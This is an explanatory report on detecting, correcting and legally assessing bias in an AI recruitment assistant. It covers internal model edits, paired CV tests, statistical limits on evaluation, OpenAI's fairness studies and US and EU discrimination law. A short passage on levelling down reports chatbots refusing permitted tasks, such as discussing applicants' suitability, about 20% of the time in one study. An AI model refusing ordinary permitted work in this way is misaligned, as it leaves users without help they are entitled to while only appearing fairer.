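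In tests on four open models, the edit always reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In settings that had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 points. The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs. An earlier attempt by another team only halved the bias and worked poorly on new prompts.

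Most companies can't use this method on a closed model because it requires access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for bias between Black and white applicants and between men and women, so it may not work for age or disability. It also doesn't remove rules that disadvantage a group without referring to it. For example, a model that no longer registers an applicant's sex can still mark the applicant down for career breaks.

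Hiding a trait from a model may increase bias in other tasks. Vedula and colleagues cite a study in which training against explicit bias increased implicit bias, because the models no longer recognised when ambiguous text involved race and so did not apply their training on avoiding stereotypes. The two findings are compatible because removing the signal helps when the model uses it to choose between applicants, but hurts when the model needs it to detect a stereotype. A provider that edits a model therefore has to test its adverts and comments as well as its rankings.

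### Filtering and re-ranking outputs

The software company can also filter the model's output without changing the model. It could have the assistant write five versions of each advert, then publish the one with the least gendered wording. If 30% of drafts contain no gendered wording, the chance that at least one of five has none is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This takes about five times as much computation and works only for wording that the filter recognises. Asking the model to check itself is unreliable. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own biased answers, it failed to detect most of the bias.

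For the ranking, the company could score each CV under several substitute names and use the average. If the CV gets 82 points as Thomas and 74 as Julia, every applicant with that CV gets 78, whatever their real name. This method guarantees that the applicant's name has no effect on the score, but it requires at least twice as many model runs. Moving women up the list until the selection rates match would be simpler, but the law limits this kind of positive action.

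### Removing names

Deleting names from CVs before the model reads them also keeps the names from affecting its output, and takes almost no effort. But much of the same information remains in the CVs. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymous CVs, from either a historically Black institution such as Howard University or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The open models favoured the applicants from the Black institutions, despite the anti-bias instructions. Differences between the colleges, such as prestige, could also explain the gap, but the internal edit for race reduced this gap too, which suggests that race was part of the cause.

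An applicant's writing is even harder to make anonymous. Rewriting every cover letter in standard English would hide dialect, but it would add another model with its own biases and could erase evidence of how well someone writes. Removing names can also make bias harder to find, because the company needs to know which groups applicants belong to in order to compare selection rates. It should keep that information separately, where data protection law allows.

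### Levelling down

A correction can close a gap between groups without helping anyone, which is called levelling down. Suppose the assistant misses 10% of suitable men and 20% of suitable women, with 1,000 suitable applicants in each group. The company could close the gap by finding 100 of the suitable women it now misses, or by making the assistant worse at assessing men until it misses 200 of them too. The second change denies 100 more men an interview and helps no women.

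Nobody has to intend it. One way to train a fairer model is to add a penalty for differences:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × (score as Thomas − score as Julia)²

The number λ determines how much the gap counts. With scores of 82 and 74, the added term is 64λ. It falls to zero if Julia's score rises to 82, but also if Thomas's falls to 74, and training will produce whichever change harms the rest of the model's performance less.

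Refusals can have the same effect. A chatbot that declines to discuss any applicant's suitability treats all groups equally but helps none of them. In the decision tests by Bai and colleagues, models refused about 20% of the time, which lowers the number of biased answers without improving the rest. Google's pause went further, preventing Gemini's users from generating any pictures of people for six months.

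A correction can make some people worse off without levelling down. If the logistics firm has 50 interview places, every place that goes to an overlooked woman comes from somebody else, but she gains. A firm may also rightly take away an advantage that one group should never have had. To tell these cases from levelling down, the firm has to report each group's results before and after a correction, because the gap alone doesn't show who gained.

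### Withdrawing a use

If no correction is good enough, the company can withdraw all or part of the feature. For example, it can switch off the ranking only for CVs in Estonian, or keep the advert writer and drop the ranking altogether. Withdrawal removes the assistant's own disparity, but the logistics firm still has to shortlist people another way. The American experiment with fictitious applications suggests that recruiters who skim thousands of applications may be more biased than the software. The company should therefore test the replacement with the same applications. The results would also matter in court, where a less discriminatory alternative can decide the case.

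### A routine for retesting

Before changing anything, the software company should divide its test material in two. It should use one part to find and correct the bias and set the other aside until it has chosen a correction. The second part needs different CVs, names, vacancies and wording, since a correction may work only on the examples used to develop it. In *ImplicitBBQ*, for instance, the five worked examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, so part of their large effect may come from familiarity with the format.

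Testing many corrections on the same material also makes some look effective when they are not. Suppose the true gap is 1.5 percentage points, each test has a standard error of 0.61 points, and the company tries 20 changes that do nothing. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average seem to reduce the gap by about 1.1 points. A single test of that change on the locked material would usually show that it doesn't work, provided the material has enough pairs.

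The locked tests should include the conditions that have brought bias back elsewhere. The company can use its customers' real adverts and company descriptions, ask for the top 10% as well as the top half, and have the assistant judge applicants both singly and side by side. The test applications should signal applicants' groups through colleges, memberships and dialect as well as names. Some requests should call for different treatment, such as an interview plan for a deaf applicant, so that the tests also detect overcorrection. The company also has to check the shortlist itself, because Zollo and colleagues show that a model can perform equally well for every group by standard measures and still lead to fewer Black and Hispanic candidates being selected.

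The testing method should stay the same from one round to the next. Zollo and colleagues found that the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs, vary a lot with the technique. A company that switches to a weaker technique after a correction could see fewer bad outputs and wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the system prompt, the sampling settings or the fine-tuning, and whenever the AI developer updates the underlying model. It should also test the assistant in real use at regular intervals. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can acquire new biases while trying out options. If the assistant adapts to feedback on whom recruiters interview, a test from before its release is weak evidence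 of how it ranks people a year later. Once the company has used the locked material to choose between corrections, it needs new material for the next round.

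## Estimating how much discrimination remains

Once the software company has chosen its corrections and run the locked tests, it can estimate how many people the assistant will still harm. Suppose the gap in shortlisting rates between the men's and women's versions of the CVs is still 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.7. If 10,000 women apply in a year, about 150 of them will on balance miss a shortlist because of their names, with an interval from 30 to 270. The company should report the estimate and both ends of the interval. If it had set a limit of 200 women, the best estimate would be within the limit, but the upper end of the interval would exceed it.

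Chhun and colleagues also focus on confidence intervals in their advice to banks and insurers on measuring bias. But these intervals account only for chance variation in the sample. They don't account for test CVs that differ from real ones, or for recruiters who use the assistant in ways nobody tested.

### When a test finds no harmful cases

Suppose the company checks 3,000 of the assistant's comments for ethnic insults and finds none. The true rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

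(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 0.1%, or 1,000 insults in a million comments. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials. One insult among the 3,000 comments would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%.

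The rule assumes independent trials, but trials that share a CV are related, as in the paired tests. If the company got its 3,000 comments by putting 30 names on each of 100 CVs, a common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of trials per CV and r is the correlation between results from the same CV. If r is 0.2, the 3,000 trials are worth only about 440, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. A test without any harmful cases provides no way to measure r, so the company has to take a value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one. Using 3,000 different CVs would avoid the problem.

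The rule also assumes that the person or software checking the comments recognises every insult. If the checker catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

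### Small groups hidden in an average

An average error rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the assistant garbles 0.1% of CVs in English and 2% of those in other languages. If 95% of the test CVs are in English, the average error rate is about 0.2%. If only 70% of real CVs are in English, the average in actual use is about 0.7%. The company can correct its estimate by weighting each language by its share of real applications, but applicants who write in Estonian still face the 2% rate.

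Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In An and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points above White men and Black men 0.30 points below them. An average that weights the two groups equally would put Black applicants 0.04 points ahead of White men, which hides the penalty for Black men.

Testing each combination of characteristics separately solves this but leaves few trials for each. If the 3,000 clean trials cover two sexes, five ethnic groups and six age bands, there are 60 combinations with 50 trials each. With 50 clean trials, the company can only rule out rates above about 6%. Statistical models can improve such estimates by using data from related groups, such as other women over 60. But they also pull each group's estimate towards those of similar groups, so they can understate the harm to a group that the assistant treats much worse. It may be better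 for the company to run extra trials on the combinations where it has most reason to expect discrimination.

### Systems that pass a test and fail in use

More trials don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Zollo and colleagues demonstrated this with four case studies. In the first, a model summarises CVs for a hiring manager. They had GPT-4o write 250 CVs without names for a social worker's job, then made four versions of each, with a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name. Five small language models summarised the CVs, and another model played the manager and decided whom to interview.

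ROUGE, a common measure of summary quality, counts how much of a reference summary's wording a summary reproduces. Each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a company relying on ROUGE might well have chosen it. But when given Llama-2-7B's summaries, the simulated manager selected White candidates at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same CVs. The manager was much less biased when Llama-2-7B summarised nameless CVs and the researchers added the names afterwards, so most of the bias came from the summaries.

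Zollo and colleagues propose measures closer to the manager's decision, such as a summary's tone, its length, and whether it mentions emotional intelligence and reliability. Gemma-2-2B treated the groups more equally on all of these, and its gap in selection rates was under 2%. In one pair of summaries by Qwen-2, "Diego Hernandez" got a better ROUGE score than "John Harris", but his summary was 276 characters shorter and less positive, and the manager rejected him. No real recruiter took part, and five models are too few to establish which measures predict selection. The software company could still apply the idea by checking whether its assistant's comments lead recruiters to different decisions.

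In the second case study, on red teaming, seven language models each wrote 1,000 provocative questions with a blank for the name of a group. The researchers filled in "women", put the questions to four chatbots and counted the toxic answers. With all seven sets combined, Llama3-8B looked the most biased of the four, but a company using only Mistral-7B's questions would have ranked it the least biased. Zollo and colleagues propose combining several red-teaming methods and publishing the code, questions and models so that others can repeat the test. In the longer term, they want researchers to develop methods whose results don't change much with small differences in procedure, instead of concentrating on more effective attacks.

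In the third, the researchers put provocative questions about gay people to chatbots, either on their own or after one, three or five harmless exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B looked worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the question came first, but consistently better when it followed other exchanges. Zollo and colleagues recommend testing models in conversations, with images and with the tools they will use, possibly in simulated environments.

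In the fourth, Stable Diffusion 3 generated images of women described as white, Asian, Latina or Black while the researchers raised the guidance scale from 3 to 13. A classifier scored how sexualised each image was. At a scale of 3 the groups had similar scores, but from 7 upwards the scores for Latina women were far higher than those for the other groups. A developer that tested only the lowest setting would have missed this difference. The proposed remedies are tools that find risky settings, a recommended range of safer ones, and warnings when a user leaves that range.

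These experiments show that such failures can happen, but they do not measure how common the failures are. The models tested are also now old. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies need further testing.

### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

A provider can make its tests more realistic by basing them on users' actual requests. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) did this at OpenAI with 1.1 million English requests from paying ChatGPT users. The study examined "first-person fairness", meaning whether a chatbot treats its own users differently, in this case because of their names. A user's name can reach ChatGPT through its stored memory of earlier chats or through the user's profile, and at the time it was available in about 15% of chats.

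The researchers took the first message of each chat and generated new answers to it under different names. They did not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. To protect privacy, they removed personal information and had GPT-4o analyse the private chats so that people had to read less of them. Human raters saw only examples from two public collections of chats, and the team checked that everything GPT-4o wrote for publication was generic.

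GPT-4o also graded stereotypes. The researchers gave it a request and two answers, one generated for a man's name and one for a woman's, and asked whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. In early trials they labelled which answer was for the man and which was for the woman, and GPT-4o rated nearly every difference harmful, even after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the labels and showed each pair in both orders.

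Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another 25% the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore calculated

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

which is zero in this example.

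For random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six models tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where it exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. In the four models compared before and after reinforcement learning, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers.

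The evidence is stronger for gender than for ethnicity. The correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, compared with 0.75 for stereotypes about Asian people, 0.67 for Black people and 0.34 for Hispanic people. The method changes only the name, so it also misses bias triggered by how people write.

A rate below 0.1% can still mean many cases. If a service handled a billion chats a day and knew the user's name in 15% of them, a rate of 0.1% would produce 150,000 stereotyped differences a day. Users would seldom notice, because each sees only the answer given to their own name. The total doesn't reflect severity, since a stereotyped fairy tale counts as much as career advice that steers a woman away from medicine.

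### What later system cards report

OpenAI has since made a version of this test routine. It now uses short conversations and more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported these scores for gender, where lower is better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
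| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 to be on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so the table shows no clear trend. The scores also aren't comparable with the 2024 rates. OpenAI chose requests to be about ten times as difficult as those in ordinary use, then divided the results by ten. That divisor is a rough adjustment, and requests that were hard for GPT-4o-mini may not be equally hard for a newer model. GPT-5.5's score therefore doesn't show that bias has increased, even though, taken literally, it would mean a net rate of 1.1% in ordinary use, more than ten times the 2024 figure.

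OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6 but presented the results only in a chart, and none of the ten main chapters of its GPT-6 Astra system card is devoted to bias. The software company therefore can't rely on system cards for a current estimate. Even a precise estimate would be about users, whereas the assistant's main risk is to applicants.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the company can compare what happens to real applicants from different groups, in addition to any monitoring the law requires. It would need a record of each applicant's score, place on the list and eventual outcome, along with the model version and settings. A single employer often has too few applicants for a useful estimate. Suppose the logistics firm receives 200 applications from men and 200 from women, and the assistant shortlists 32% of the men and 28% of the women. The gap is 4 percentage points, but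 its 95% interval runs from −5 to 13. If the software company pooled 20,000 applications from each group across all its customers and found the same gap, the interval would narrow to between 3 and 5 points. It would also have to examine large customers separately, because pooling can hide an employer whose adverts or settings produce a much larger gap.

Real men and women also differ in experience and in the jobs they apply for, so a gap in outcomes isn't necessarily caused by discrimination. The company could test for discrimination by rerunning a sample of real applications with only the names changed. OpenAI similarly uses de-identified user traffic to estimate rates of harmful content.

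Complaints can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, such as a comment that mocks an applicant's religion. But they are a poor measure of how often problems occur, because rejected applicants rarely see their ranking or anyone else's. A fall in complaints could mean the assistant has improved, or that people have given up complaining.

After a model update, the company can run the old and new versions on the same requests and count the cases in which only one fails. OpenAI used a paired test of this kind to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor on harmful content. The score for hateful content fell from 0.904 to 0.827, which was not statistically significant, but a smaller drop for sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806, was significant. A company that treats every non-significant result as "no change" could therefore overlook a large deterioration, especially if it has few test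 cases. It should state the largest deterioration its test could have missed.

Outside researchers can check a provider's work only if they have suitable access. Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions that place a user's profile before a request, so that others could run similar tests. But they could not share the private chats, and outsiders could not exactly reproduce ChatGPT's memory feature. Outsiders could therefore reproduce only the profile condition, although stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory.

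The software company faces a similar problem with the developer of its underlying model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes disclosing the context and supply chain of general-purpose systems and evaluating them under different design decisions and inputs. It does not prescribe an outcome, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because many uses of these systems are unknown when developers build them. For the recruitment assistant, useful disclosures would include advance notice of updates and the conditions under which the developer tested for bias.

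### Missing data on protected characteristics

To compare outcomes by group, deployers need to know who belongs to which group, and most don't. A CV often suggests the applicant's sex and age, but rarely states ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information, and many employers prefer not to ask. The problem can also arise in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, Workday says that age data was missing.

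Financial firms long tried to prevent discrimination by leaving sensitive characteristics out of their models, an approach that Chhun and colleagues consider largely obsolete. A model can infer ethnic origin from other data even if the firm has never recorded it, and without those records the firm can't directly compare results across ethnic groups. At workshops held by the French supervisor in 2025, banks and insurers wanted clearer guidance from the authorities on how to apply the fairness rules.

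The logistics firm could ask applicants to fill in a voluntary survey, stored separately from their applications. But people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. If only 30% respond, the survey could show equal shortlisting rates even if the assistant treats the other 70% unequally. An independent organisation could hold the answers and give the firm only totals, which might encourage more people to respond.

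Software can also guess a person's group from their name, but its mistakes usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 5% of applicants, and the software correctly identifies 80% of its members but wrongly includes 5% of everyone else. More than half of the people it assigns to the group will not be members. If the mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's decisions, a true gap of 5 percentage points will appear as about 2.2. A name that indicates ethnic origin in the United States may also not do so in Estonia, and no name indicates a disability.

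Paired tests avoid the problem because the tester chooses the names. But they miss a penalty for career breaks, and measuring how many people lose out through such a penalty requires outcome data. If a group has 20 applicants a year and 30% are shortlisted, even five years of complete records would leave that rate uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

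## Comparing what remains with legal thresholds

Neither the EU directives nor the American statutes set a numerical threshold, so an estimate that 150 out of 10,000 women will miss a shortlist because of their names isn't enough to determine whether that outcome is lawful. In the United States, federal agencies adopted a rough ratio as a screening guide and judges used statistical significance tests, while the EU's top court has relied on phrases such as "considerably more".

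These thresholds apply to disparate impact and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination has no minimum size. In the EU, a single applicant who shows that the assistant marked her down for being a woman has a case, however small the average gap, so the software company can't use a threshold to excuse the effect of an applicant's name. Thresholds matter for gaps in real outcomes, such as the gap caused by penalizing career breaks.

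### The four-fifths rule

The American ratio comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them with three other federal bodies and is now withdrawing them. They cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for a disparity the employer has to justify.

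Suppose the assistant shortlists 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, or 30% and 22.5%. The ratio is 0.225/0.30 = 0.75, so the assistant fails. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is the combined rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. This gives z = 0.075/√(0.2625 × 0.7375 × 0.01) ≈ 1.7, which is below the usual cut-off of 1.96. Larger groups can produce the opposite result.

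| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 0.75 (fails) | 1.7 (not significant) |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 (passes) | 7.1 (significant) |
| 3,250 of 10,000 | 3,100 of 10,000 | 0.95 (passes) | 2.3 (significant) |

In the second row, 500 fewer women than men get an interview, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred billion tries. The third row applies the shortlisting rates from the paired test to real applicants. The rule would allow a much larger gap than the one in either row. If the assistant shortlisted half of the men, it could shortlist only 4,000 of 10,000 women, 1,000 fewer than at the men's rate, and still pass.

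The rule also raises false alarms when groups are small. If the assistant gave every man and woman the same 30% chance, a test on 200 of each would produce a ratio below 0.8, for one sex or the other, about 14% of the time. This would almost never happen with 1,000 of each.

The result also depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, Black police officers challenged a drug test on hair samples. About 1.3% of Black officers tested positive, compared with about 0.3% of white officers. The pass rates were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.99, but Black officers failed more than four times as often. In 2014 a federal appeals court accepted the difference as enough to start a disparate impact case because it was statistically significant, and declined to require that it also be large.

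A ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from liability. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. The second exception matters for the recruitment assistant, because an advert that deters all but the strongest women could make the assistant's shortlisting ratio look better. A ratio below 0.8 may be weak evidence of adverse impact if the numbers are small. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices described the 0.8 threshold as no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts".

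An employer can't rely on balanced final results either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than white candidates, but the Supreme Court held that those who had failed the test could still challenge it. Similarly, if the logistics firm's recruiters made up for a skewed ranking by hiring more women from the shortlist, the women who never reached it could still sue.

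### Significance tests in court

American courts began using significance tests in 1977, in a case about juries. Mexican Americans made up 79% of a Texas county's population but only 39% of the people summoned for grand juries (339 of 870). The Supreme Court noted that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random, and this gap was about 29 standard deviations. Courts soon applied the same test to hiring, although the justices in *Watson* declined to treat any particular number as decisive.

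A significance test measures how confidently one can rule out chance, which depends on both the sample size and the size of the gap. The result can therefore depend on whom the applicant sues. In the monitoring example, the gap of 32% against 28% gives a z of only 0.9 for the logistics firm, which has 200 applications from each sex, so the firm could plausibly blame chance. The software company could pool 20,000 applications from each sex, which would raise z to 8.7. For a vendor that handles millions of applications, almost any gap will be statistically significant, even one too small for a court to care about.

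Reporting the ratio with a confidence interval avoids much of this trouble. For 60 and 45 out of 200 each, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.05, so the assistant might be putting women at a large disadvantage or none at all. For 5,000 and 4,500 out of 10,000 each, it runs from 0.87 to 0.93, which shows a real but moderate gap.

### The European court's phrases

The EU directives define indirect discrimination by a "particular disadvantage" but don't specify how large it must be. In older sex discrimination cases, the EU's top court asked whether a rule affected "considerably more" women than men, or whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women could satisfy it.

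The *Seymour-Smith* case shows that phrases such as "considerably smaller percentage" do not set a clear threshold. The case challenged a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the EU court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met it, but added that a lesser gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted and was large enough. The claimants still lost because the government had justified the rule.

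In *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian case from 2015, an electricity company had mounted its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and under two metres elsewhere. The court held that a particular disadvantage need not be serious or obvious, as long as the measure mainly disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin. The threshold may therefore be lower than the older wording suggests.

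Mittelstadt argues in his handbook for equality bodies that such phrases are hard to express as numbers. In *Seymour-Smith*, two courts reached different conclusions from much the same statistics, which supports his view. A provider can interpret "considerably" to mean a ratio below 0.8, but European judges don't have to accept that interpretation.

### Whether the law should fix a number

With a fixed threshold, a company knows before testing which results would be a problem. The threshold also makes "fairness hacking" harder, because the company can't choose a lenient limit after seeing the result. An agency with few staff can use it to screen thousands of employers, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can tell quickly whether a case is worth pursuing. If the standard is a phrase such as "considerably more", they all have to guess, and a wrong guess harms the applicant most.

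But a single number suits some decisions much better than others. A ratio of 0.85 in a process that rejects nearly everyone may affect only a handful of people, while the same ratio in a program that decides on emergency care could lead to deaths. A threshold also gives companies a target. A provider whose assistant scores 0.81 has little reason to improve it, and an employer at 0.79 may be tempted to add two women to the shortlist without examining why other women dropped out.

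These objections are much weaker if falling below the threshold only triggers an investigation, as the drafters of the guidelines intended. A false alarm then only requires the employer to do some analysis. The problem arises when companies treat a pass as permission, as the software company would if it made 0.8 its only criterion for acceptability. It could instead use a stricter ratio to trigger investigations and set a separate limit on how many suitable people the assistant may wrongly exclude.

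### Justifying a disparity

Once a claimant has shown a disparity, the main question is usually whether the job justifies the criterion that caused it, rather than how large the disparity is. Requiring a forklift licence for a forklift job might be lawful even if it gave women a selection ratio of 0.3, while preferring a CV template popular among men would be hard to defend even if the ratio were 0.85.

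In the EU, the leading test comes from *Bilka*, a 1986 case about a German department store that excluded many part-time workers, mostly women, from its pension scheme. Under this test, a practice must meet a real business need and be an appropriate and necessary way to meet it. The logistics firm probably has a real need to reduce the number of CVs it reads. It would be harder for the firm to show that penalising career breaks is an appropriate way to do this, because it would need evidence that people without breaks do the job better.

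In the United States, a selection method must be job-related, and the 1978 guidelines set out how to validate it. The employer can show that scores predict performance, that the test reproduces important parts of the job, as a typing test does for typists, or that it measures a trait the job requires.

The assistant's ranking is harder to validate. If the firm compared the scores of 60 people it hired with their later appraisals and found a correlation of 0.2, the 95% interval would be about −0.06 to 0.43. That interval includes zero, so the scores might not predict appraisals at all.

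### Searching for an alternative when changes are cheap

Even a justified practice can still be unlawful if there is a less discriminatory alternative, and software makes such alternatives much easier to find. Before employers used software, a claimant might have had to propose a new exam that would take months to develop and validate. The software company can produce a new version of its assistant by editing one sentence of the system prompt, then compare the old and new versions on the same CVs.

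Suppose it tests four versions on applications that reviewers have already assessed, with these results:

| Version | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's | Suitable applicants missed |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.76 | 15% |
| Prompt tells the model to ignore career breaks | 0.90 | 15% |
| Different underlying model | 0.84 | 13% |
| Fine-tuned with a heavy penalty for gaps | 0.97 | 22% |

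If tests on new material give the same results, the current version is very hard to defend, because the new prompt reduces the disparity without lowering quality and the other model improves both figures. Choosing between those two is a matter of judgement. The fourth version comes closest to equal rates but misses many more suitable people, so an employer could reasonably argue that it serves the purpose less well.

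How far a company has to search for alternatives is less clear. Title VII refers to an employer that "refuses" to adopt an alternative, which suggests that the employer had a chance to adopt it. An applicant who lacks access to the model can do little of this testing herself. She may have to persuade a court to make the company disclose its records or let her expert run the system.

Test records give companies a reason not to test. If a company tests 40 versions and releases one with an avoidable gap, its records document the alternative it rejected. Not testing avoids creating that record, but it also leaves the company without evidence that its practice was necessary. Courts could reduce this incentive by counting the failure to run an inexpensive test against the employer.

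An alternative can be a small addition to the existing process. In the Boston case, the same appeals court accepted in 2016 that the hair test was job-related. It still sent the case back, because a jury could find that adding a follow-up series of urine tests would have served the police just as well. For the assistant, the equivalent might be to have a person review every CV that looks suitable but that the model marked down after a career break.

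The timing of a correction also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the majority allowed employers to consider, before using a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The software company therefore faces less legal risk if it chooses between versions before a vacancy opens. Rerunning an actual ranking because one group did better would look much more like New Haven's decision. Title VII also expressly forbids adjusting scores or cut-offs by race or sex.

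### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. The office's formal opinion of 9 June, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that they were not.

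The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure private parties to do so. The office argues that disparate impact liability creates this pressure. Nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so an employer can protect itself from lawsuits by considering racial totals when it makes decisions. The office's main example is New Haven's treatment of its firefighters.

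The office reads Title VII narrowly but does not conclude that the statute itself is void. On its reading, a disparity matters only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. The phrase comes from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. The office also cites *Louisiana v. Callais* as support, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act along similar lines.

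The office then sets three limits on claims. The employer would only have to show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Common selection methods such as aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless the claimant showed otherwise. Ranking CVs against a job description would almost certainly pass, and a penalty for career breaks probably would too.

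The claimant would also have to identify the specific practice, plausibly allege from the outset that it caused the disparity, and later prove it. This would be difficult for an applicant who knows only that software rejected her. Title VII lets a claimant treat an employer's whole process as one practice if its elements can't be separated. That may well describe a language model's ranking, but the office does not discuss this provision.

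Finally, the claimant would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, given its cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the claimant loses. Of the four versions in the example, the new prompt and the different model might still qualify, but the fourth would not.

This last limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of the office's reasoning. The office regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer could then be discriminating if it adopts a new prompt because it narrows a racial gap, but liable for disparate impact if it refuses that prompt. The employer could avoid both risks by choosing the prompt for its quality alone, but the office gives little guidance for cases where two versions are equally good and differ only in their effects on groups.

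In criticizing the 1978 guidelines, the office focuses on validation. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that links scores to performance, and argues that these go far beyond what the statute requires. It never mentions the four-fifths ratio. It also expressly declines to address disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law, so its conclusions don't directly affect the age claim against Workday.

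### The replies, and the opinion's legal force

The Justice Department announced that employers could use tests generally related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups had different results. But the department cannot guarantee that protection. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026) explains that the opinion affects only executive agencies, and that courts must continue to apply the statute and the Supreme Court's interpretation of it. Private applicants can still sue, and so can states under their own laws.

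Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published on 1 July. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also forbidden practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't depend on motive. They add that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence and that *Callais* concerned electoral districts that legislators had deliberately drawn by race. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions, and warn that the opinion would encourage untested AI screening.

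But the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), welcomed the opinion as a setback for diversity quotas and a step towards judging people by their ability.

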